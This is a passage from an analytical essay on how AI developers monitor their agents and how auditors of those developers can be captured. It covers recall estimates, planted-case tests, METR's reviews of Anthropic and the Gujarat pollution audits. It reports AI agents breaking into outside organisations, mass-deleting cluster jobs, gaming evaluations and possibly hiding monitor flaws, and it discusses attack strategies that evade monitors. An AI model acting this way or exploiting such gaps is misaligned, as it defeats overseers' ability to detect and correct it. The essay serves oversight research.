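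Calculating the limit also requires a value of *R* for the kind of event the developer fears. If recall for that kind could be anywhere between 1% and 50%, the limit could be anywhere from 6 missed cases to 300. If recall could be zero, there is no limit. Anthropic's April update shows how much recall can vary. The company's prompt-and-completion monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but about 0% of attacks that used the best strategy found by a METR staff member. Silence from that monitor is therefore good evidence against behaviour like that in the transcripts, but almost no evidence against such attacks.

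### OpenAI's five quiet months

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents produced a quiet stream. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately provoking misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some that they had not reported.

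If we cautiously read "tens of millions" as 10 million and assume perfect recall, the rule of three puts the rate of top-level cases below 3 in 10 million. But a scheming model would try to avoid detection, so recall for scheming is probably the hardest to know. The alerts from provoked misbehaviour show that the monitor detects some of it, but calculating recall also requires the number of attempts that raised no alert.

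A lack of flags is evidence only about the activity the monitor read. OpenAI had estimated that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring, but Charnock and colleagues point out that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cyber evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts of that incident, because software containers had reset and runs had ended early.

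#### Why agreement with employees proves little

The match between the monitor's flags and the employees' reports may be evidence of high recall. Capture-recapture estimation, which biologists use to count animals, shows the conditions under which it would be.

To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If 30% of a second catch carry marks, the first catch probably took about 30% of all the fish. Here the monitor's correct flags are the first catch and the employees' reports are the second. If the monitor finds *m* bad cases, employees report *e*, and *b* cases are on both lists, then:

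estimated recall of the monitor = *b*/*e*

estimated total of bad cases = *me*/*b*

At OpenAI, every reported case was on both lists, so *b* equals *e*. The estimated recall is therefore 100% and the estimated total is *m*, which would mean the monitor missed nothing.

The method works only if being in one catch doesn't make a case more likely to be in the other. Some fish are easier to catch than others, and if both nets take mainly those, the biologist will underestimate how many fish are in the lake. Some bad cases are also easier to catch than others, as in this invented example.

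| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad cases | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Monitor finds | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Employees report | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| On both lists | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The monitor found 130 of the 400 bad cases, a recall of 32.5%, but the estimate is 130 bad cases and a recall of 100%. The estimated recall would still be 100% if the monitor had found none of the subtle cases, because employees never report a subtle case that could expose the failure. GovAI makes the same objection without a numerical example.

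The result has some value, since a monitor that missed what employees could see for themselves would be seriously flawed. Its value depends on the number of reports. A perfect match on 20 reports would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14% on obvious cases, and a perfect match on five with a rate as high as 45%.

A second list that misses different acts, such as a network log, would be a better check. If the log recorded 20 unauthorised connections and the monitor had flagged 12 of them, the monitor's recall for that kind of act would be about 60%.

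Anthropic has a very small list of this type. It tested its monitor on seven internal transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks, many of which had been found by other means. The current version flagged five, which is consistent with a recall anywhere from 29% to 96%.

Two more incidents show why such a comparison should use what reaches researchers at the end of the pipeline. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the later stages did not pass the incidents on to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed the second stage to emphasise other risks. A comparison based only on the monitor's flags would count both incidents as successes.

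### GovAI's assessment of what companies disclose

GovAI's 2026 assessment concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not published enough for outsiders to judge how effective offline monitoring is. It identifies no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring. The table lists the assessment's five recommendations beside the public evidence on each, most of which comes from Anthropic's April update and from Pistillo and colleagues.

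| GovAI recommends that companies | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment | Anthropic gives sampling rates by type of traffic, and OpenAI gives a coverage figure for coding agents |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Anthropic gives one result, from five transcripts |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | None |
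| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Anthropic says that people almost always review transcripts within a week, and OpenAI has given times for single incidents |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Detection rates differ greatly between sets of attacks |

GovAI complained that Anthropic reports only how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. Anthropic's test of one monitor's second stage, a filter that discards 95% of the monitor's flags, answers part of this complaint. Anthropic inserted five transcripts, which staff had written for an internal exercise, into one day's traffic, and the filter surfaced four of them. With so few cases, the filter's true recall for such attacks could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic also changes its filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, so the result may no longer apply to the filter in use. It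 did not run a similar test on the second stage of its other monitor.

There is even less evidence about human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who receive the flags. They quote Anthropic's admission in August that it had not extensively evaluated its summaries and human review, and they note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

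### A test from the log to the response

Other industries already test their human inspectors this way. Pistillo and colleagues give two examples from the United States: the Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but has not told them. They propose that AI developers plant flaws, such as a backdoored code change, across all agent activity and count how many get past both monitors and people.

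A planted case should enter the pipeline as early as possible. In the stolen password example, the testers could have an agent use a dummy password on a copy of the server. The normal software would then record the run, and the test would show whether the log contained the two lines that matter. The testers wouldn't learn this if they gave the monitor a finished transcript. Random sampling doesn't need a live test, because a developer that reads 0.2% of some traffic already knows it will miss 99.8% of the planted cases there. It can let every planted case through the sampling step and multiply the measured detection rate by the sampling rate afterwards.

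Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted. A few people outside the review team can keep the list and, if a reviewer escalates a planted case, step in before anyone shuts down real work. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research expect such tests to overstate detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when a case looks like a test. Putting the bad act inside a real record can make the case look less like one. Apollo did this when it tested Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, two automated checkers of agents' actions.

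The people who build a monitor should not know about some of the types of attack used to test it, or the test will measure how well they prepared for it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected around 90% of the ways of cheating that Anthropic already knew about and tested. Recall for unknown ways of cheating could be much lower.

In METR's exercise, an earlier version of Anthropic's monitor largely stopped 5 of 10 attack strategies that took moderate human effort, and a later version stopped the equivalent of 7.5. But METR had developed most of the attacks against the earlier version, so part of the improvement may have come from the later version facing attacks that weren't designed for it.

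The developer should also report results separately for each level of severity. If a pipeline catches 95% of 80 minor attacks and 40% of 20 severe ones, its overall recall is 84%, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that the pipeline misses most severe attacks.

Time to detection matters for the same reason. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted thefts within an hour, another 20 within a week and the rest never, recall is 80%. But if each theft takes two hours to complete, reviewers find only 60 in time to stop them. An average delay would hide this, especially if it left out the 20 thefts they never found.

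Part of the test is worth running during a burst of alarms. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that reviews 50 a week, a backlog that would take almost two years to clear. A pipeline that performs well in a calm week might therefore fail during an incident, when the developer most needs it.

Reviewers' time limits the size of the test. To be 95% confident that recall for one kind of attack is above 95%, a developer needs to plant 59 cases and miss none. Ten kinds of attack would need 590 cases, which would take nearly twelve weeks for reviewers who read 50 cases a week, even if they read only planted ones.

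A design that needs less human review runs many cases through the automated stages and gives reviewers a random selection of the cases those stages forward. If the automated stages forward 560 of 1,000 attacks, and reviewers confirm 48 of a random 60, recall after the sampling step is 0.56 × 0.8, or about 45%. If half of all activity is read, overall recall is about 22%, the figure from the start of the section. The developer can then repeat the automated part of the test whenever it changes a filter.

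### What artificial cases cannot establish

Before deployment, a developer has no real examples of the behaviour it fears, so it must choose artificial attacks to test its monitor. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) studies how a monitor's measured miss rate varies with that choice. Anthropic's April figures for its prompt-and-completion monitor vary across almost the full possible range.

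| Test cases | Share that the monitor caught |
|---|---:|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Agents attempting a harmful side task, with visible reasoning | 97% |
| A benchmark of hard cases | 87% |
| The same benchmark within much longer transcripts | 32% to 63% |
| METR's strategies of moderate effort | 7.5 of 10 strategies |
| METR's best strategy | about 0% |

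The benchmark results come from a very slightly different monitor, and Anthropic considers the test that produced the 32% figure less like its normal practice. Even without those rows, there is no single recall figure. A bad result is more informative than a good one because one strategy that reliably evades the monitor proves it has a weakness. A high score shows only that the monitor catches the strategies the testers thought of.

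The monitored model may not use a flaw in the monitor that a human expert can find. When METR had models write attacks, with varying amounts of information about the best strategy, the monitor caught the equivalent of 14 out of 15. This is encouraging for the models of early 2026, but it is weaker evidence about later models, or about a model that deliberately wrote weak attacks to hide a flaw it knew about in the monitor.

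That last possibility has become more plausible. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) say that evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

Planted cases also can't show how often real agents misbehave, because the testers decide how many bad cases there are. The test measures recall, which the developer still has to combine with data from real traffic. Some misbehaviour is also hard to plant. An agent that deliberately does mediocre safety research leaves no forbidden command in the log, and a tester would have trouble producing a convincing example or deciding which flag would count as a success.

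### Monitoring as one layer among several

Anthropic doesn't claim that its monitors catch everything. The April update calls offline monitoring a significant layer of defence against threats the company could recover from. Staff also review the model's code and research, security controls limit what it can reach, and audits look for misalignment before deployment. In one exercise, monitoring caught harmful behaviour by a model that an audit had failed to detect. Anthropic had trained the model to put flaws into code under conditions that its audits rarely produced.

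The company also argues that a model willing to attack once would probably attack several times, giving the monitors more than one chance to catch it. If the misses are independent, two attacks give a 96% chance of at least one detection when recall is 80%, but only about 40% when recall is 22%.

Anthropic supports the argument with a calculation. Suppose a model attacks at each of *n* opportunities with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and for large *n* it is then about 37%. So even a model that chooses this *p* in order to attack exactly once has about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice.

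The 63% is correct, but it includes about a 37% chance that the model never attacks. When it does attack, it stops at one attack about 58% of the time. A model less prone to attack would be even more likely to stop at one if it attacked at all. The calculation therefore doesn't show that an attacker would probably attack again and give the monitors a second chance to catch it. That conclusion holds only if the model attacks fairly often, which is plausible for careless misbehaviour but less so for a rare, carefully chosen act.

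Layers of oversight also protect less when they depend on the same thing. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight relies on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen. Monitors, audits and incident investigations all use that reasoning, so they could weaken together.

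In his thezvi post on the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz paraphrases one of Anthropic's arguments as a claim that it would notice if its models were badly misbehaving. He objects that Anthropic did not notice its models had broken into real organisations until events at OpenAI prompted a search. He also doubts that a dangerous model would stand out, because Anthropic already detects and tolerates lesser misbehaviour that might look much the same.

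Routine monitoring caught none of the four known break-ins. If they are a fair sample, end-to-end recall for such incidents was below about 53%. According to Anthropic's July account, the evaluations ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse, and the company had already acknowledged in its April update that offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations. The break-ins are therefore weak evidence about how well the monitors recognise trouble, but they do count against the claim that the company would notice it, which depends on coverage as much as on recognition. Anthropic's own replay also suggests that its main monitor would probably have missed the most serious break-in even if it had been running.

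Monitoring is still useful where it runs, despite the late discoveries. Anthropic's pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took in internal use, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. Stored transcripts also made the later searches possible, and finding a break-in after months still lets a company warn the victims and fix the cause. But a developer that cites an absence of flags as evidence of safety has to say which activity was monitored and what recall it measured there. Judging by the public figures, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can yet do this for its whole pipeline.

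## Auditors who depend on the developer

An outside auditor could measure a pipeline's coverage and recall and publish the results, but it has to be willing to report bad results about a company that gives it access and may also pay it. Auditor capture occurs when an auditor's interests or dependence lead it to favour the party it audits.

An auditor can be captured without being bribed. An auditor paid by the developer may worry about losing years of repeat work. One that charges nothing can still depend on the developer for access, because an organisation that studies the most advanced models has little to study if companies stop sharing them. Individual auditors may hope for a job at the developer or may have worked there before. Auditors who share a developer's outlook may accept its arguments too easily even if they have nothing to gain.

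A developer that controls publication can mislead the public even when its auditors are honest. Suppose auditors write ten reviews, three critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones. Readers see eight reviews, only one of them critical, and each can truthfully state that the developer changed nothing in it.

A bad audit can result from incompetence, lack of access or capture. Suppose a second-stage filter keeps discarding correct flags, and an auditor reports that the pipeline works well. The auditor may not have known how to test the filter (incompetence), the developer may have refused to show it the discarded flags (lack of access), or the auditor may have found the fault and called it minor to keep the contract (capture). Training would fix the incompetence and more records would fix the lack of access, but neither would help with capture.

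Errors can help distinguish incompetent auditors from captured ones. Incompetent auditors should sometimes be too harsh, while captured ones err mostly in the client's favour. A captured auditor's reports should also change when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### When softening a finding pays

A simple model shows when an auditor gains by softening a finding. Let *B* be the value of the future business it expects from the developer, and *d* the amount by which an honest report raises the chance of losing that business. Let *q* be the chance that someone discovers a softened report, and *L* what the auditor loses if they do. Softening pays when:

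*dB* > *qL*

Suppose an auditing firm expects $1 million in future profit from a developer, and a damning report would raise the chance of losing that profit by 40 percentage points. Publishing the damning report would then cost the firm $400,000 on average. If the firm softens the report, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $3 million in fines and clients, which is an average cost of $150,000. The firm is therefore $250,000 better off on average if it softens the report.

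Each reform in the table changes one term and is enough to make honesty pay in this invented case.

| Reform | What changes | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of softening |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| An outside body chooses the auditor | *d* falls from 40% to 10% | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| A common fund pays most of the fees | *B* falls to $300,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
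| A second team rechecks some of the work | *q* rises from 5% to 20% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Penalties become heavier | *L* rises to $10 million | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Accurate auditors earn a $300,000 bonus | A softened report forfeits the bonus | $400,000 | $450,000 |

Paying auditors more can help or hurt. If the developer chooses the auditor, a higher fee raises *B* and makes the auditor more dependent. If an outside body chooses auditors and strikes off dishonest ones, a higher fee raises *L*, because the auditor has more to lose.

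The model covers only deliberate choices, so it leaves out auditors who sincerely agree with the developer. Changing fees or penalties would have little effect on their judgment.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested several of these reforms together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator.

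Auditors needed certification, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements despite these safeguards.

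The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
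- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to retake a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

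Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the usual system, without warning the plants' auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% of plants above it.

The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

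| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the reform still reported far more readings just below the particle limit than the back-checkers found.

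Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms' reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the reform. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incompetence can't explain the difference. A stricter comparison, which also used the back-checks to allow for changes in the plants' real emissions, showed a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

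More honest reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

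The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often still exceeded it. The audits worked because the regulator read them and had the power to punish plants, and the dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of the cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above the limit.

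The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Back-checks would do little if plants kept rehiring lenient auditors, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. They estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, benefits of $7,300. The study lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

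### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks created complex securities, many of which were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle debts together and sell shares in the payments. The banks usually chose and paid the agencies that rated these securities, and a high rating made a security easier to sell.

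Two 2011 studies summarised by Duflo and colleagues suggest that this affected the ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged CDOs more accurately than the team closer to the business side, so the agency evidently had people who could make better judgements. The gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

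Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger *B*.

The reforms that followed mostly still let clients choose their rating agency. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required agencies to receive payment up front. This protected the fee for the current rating, but an agency could still lose the next contract. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, and that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor.

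AI auditing differs from both cases, and most of the differences make it harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so random assignment was possible. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and few organisations have the skills to audit them. Random assignment has no effect if only one auditor is qualified.

A softened finding about AI is also harder to discover. Back-checkers in Gujarat could retake a pollution reading within days, and borrowers eventually repay their debts or default. But suppose a developer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1%. There is still a 99% chance that no catastrophe happens that year, in which case the auditor who endorsed the estimate will look right. Claims about a monitor are easier to check, because a second team could rerun the auditor's test or reread a random sample of the same transcripts,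 much as the back-checkers did with pollution readings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat and the rating agencies, it accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. AI companies do give it access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In the model, *B* is therefore smaller than for a paid auditor, but it isn't zero.

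METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what an auditor can learn from access. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not put pressure on the models' chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

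In its review, METR also had to take much on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into newer models. It wanted to check Anthropic's answers about training by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff too, but METR had completed only one such interview by publication. That employee's account matched Anthropic's answers.

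An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. METR says Anthropic fixed many of the problems it had raised, which is what a good review should achieve. But the count would also fall if the reviewers had softened their judgement, and someone who reads only the published version can't tell which explanation is right.

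METR dealt with this in 2026 by publishing reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports, and it recommends reading the review of the original. METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but called several supporting claims weak. Its main objection was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests.

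METR also said that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody then knew about the January break-in by an early version of the model. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened in a test. But an auditor that is reassured by a lack of incidents depends on the developer to find them. This dependence comes from limited access and knowledge, and does not suggest that the developer has captured the auditor.

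In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI could automate research and development (R&D). It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

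The terms changed considerably between reviews.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, other internal documents and answers from staff | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
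| R&D review, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with some exceptions | No veto, but could require redactions in narrow categories |

Anthropic did not use its veto over the October 2026 review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor changes after its comments but kept the same conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but it doesn't show how often a veto matters, because reviews that a developer blocks are never published.

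The fullest test so far came in November. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement at an awkward time, when Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, which is some evidence against capture.

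However, Anthropic redacted a lot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

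His reason may be good, but outsiders can't judge it without the details. METR's terms let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Readers therefore know that something was left out, but they have to trust METR about what it was. A second auditor with the same access could check METR's conclusions without making the details public.

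### The incident investigation and the embedded team

METR is also investigating the four break-ins by Anthropic's models. Anthropic says their agreement gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows staff to share confidential information with METR. The first term is eight weeks, which the two sides can agree to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

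That promise matters because an investigator that needs the company's consent to continue has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A contract that let METR extend the investigation without that consent would remove the problem. METR's November reports don't contain the investigation's results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the work behind those reports was separate from the investigation.

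METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI was much shorter, and METR took no payment for it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is a more permanent arrangement, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised something similar. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers now had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

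Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic more reason to avoid unreasonable redactions, though METR's judgment is still the only outside check on them.

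These terms are better than those the companies first wanted. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. It adds that experts worry about independence because the two companies choose their own evaluators.

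Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's requirements for an evaluator, which include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. METR's embedded researchers also work separately from colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who can't see their work. Like the separate teams at the rating agency, this could help by making the people who judge less involved in the rest of the relationship. But the embedded team still depends on Anthropic's cooperation to do its job.

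METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's scheme has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

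A trial period is a sensible way to find out whether an organisation can handle secrets. It also gives the reviewer a reason to seek Anthropic's approval while deciding how critical to be. There is no sign that this has affected SecureBio's work, but Anthropic could remove the incentive by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance and letting someone else decide whether an evaluator has met them.

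### What the accord and two state bills would change

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

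The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored an auditor's findings might suffer bad publicity but would not break the law. The regulator in Gujarat, by contrast, had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. A promise to appoint an auditor also does little to prevent capture if the company still chooses the auditor, pays them and decides what they can see.

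Two California bills from 2025 focus on auditors and certifiers instead. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. In the model, this would raise the chance that an auditor is caught and perhaps how much the auditor then loses. The bill would help more if the agency also rechecked some audits, since outsiders who never see the evidence have little to report.

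An early version of SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would have reason to seek certification because it would give them some protection in lawsuits. If they could choose among several certifiers, the certifiers might compete for their business by being lenient, as rating agencies had reason to do. The attorney general could withdraw a lenient body's designation, but would first have to detect the leniency.

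A law closer to the Gujarat reform would charge every large developer a fee, pay auditors from the pooled fees and have a public body assign the auditors for fixed terms. It would also need to guarantee them access, because even an independent auditor can fail if the developer withholds the logs.

### Whether good audits need closeness

Defenders of the present arrangements can argue that useful auditing requires a close, trusting relationship with the developer. An auditor has to understand complicated systems that change every few weeks, and employees have to feel safe telling it about problems. An outsider assigned by the government might not know what to ask, and might get little more than formal answers.

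The evidence supports the part about access. Anthropic corrected its claim about training pressure only after METR had seen internal material and asked a detailed question. Anthropic also found the fourth break-in just by preparing files for METR. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the text of a report, so they could not have checked its numbers however independent they were.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business. Changing an AI developer's auditors every few months would waste much of what they had learned.

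But none of this requires the developer to choose the auditor or to have the power to end its work. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison supports having auditors work closely with the developer, but regulators choose the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Keeping auditors at a distance doesn't guarantee honesty either. Auditors in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each plant, and under the usual system they still falsified their readings.

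Auditors who work beside a developer's staff every day may come to share their views. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Their own experiment gives some reason for optimism, since changing incentives eliminated most of the false readings. However, a pollution reading leaves less room for sincere bias than a judgement about whether an AI system is safe. Fixed terms of two or three years and a second team that rechecks part of the work would limit this risk while keeping most of the benefits of close contact.

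The relationship between an auditor and a developer also has to survive unfavourable findings. METR sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026 and received more access in October, so such criticism evidently did not end the relationship. This is good evidence of how Anthropic treats criticism of its reasoning, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a finding that a model was too dangerous to use. METR agreed with Anthropic in all its sabotage and R&D reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low.
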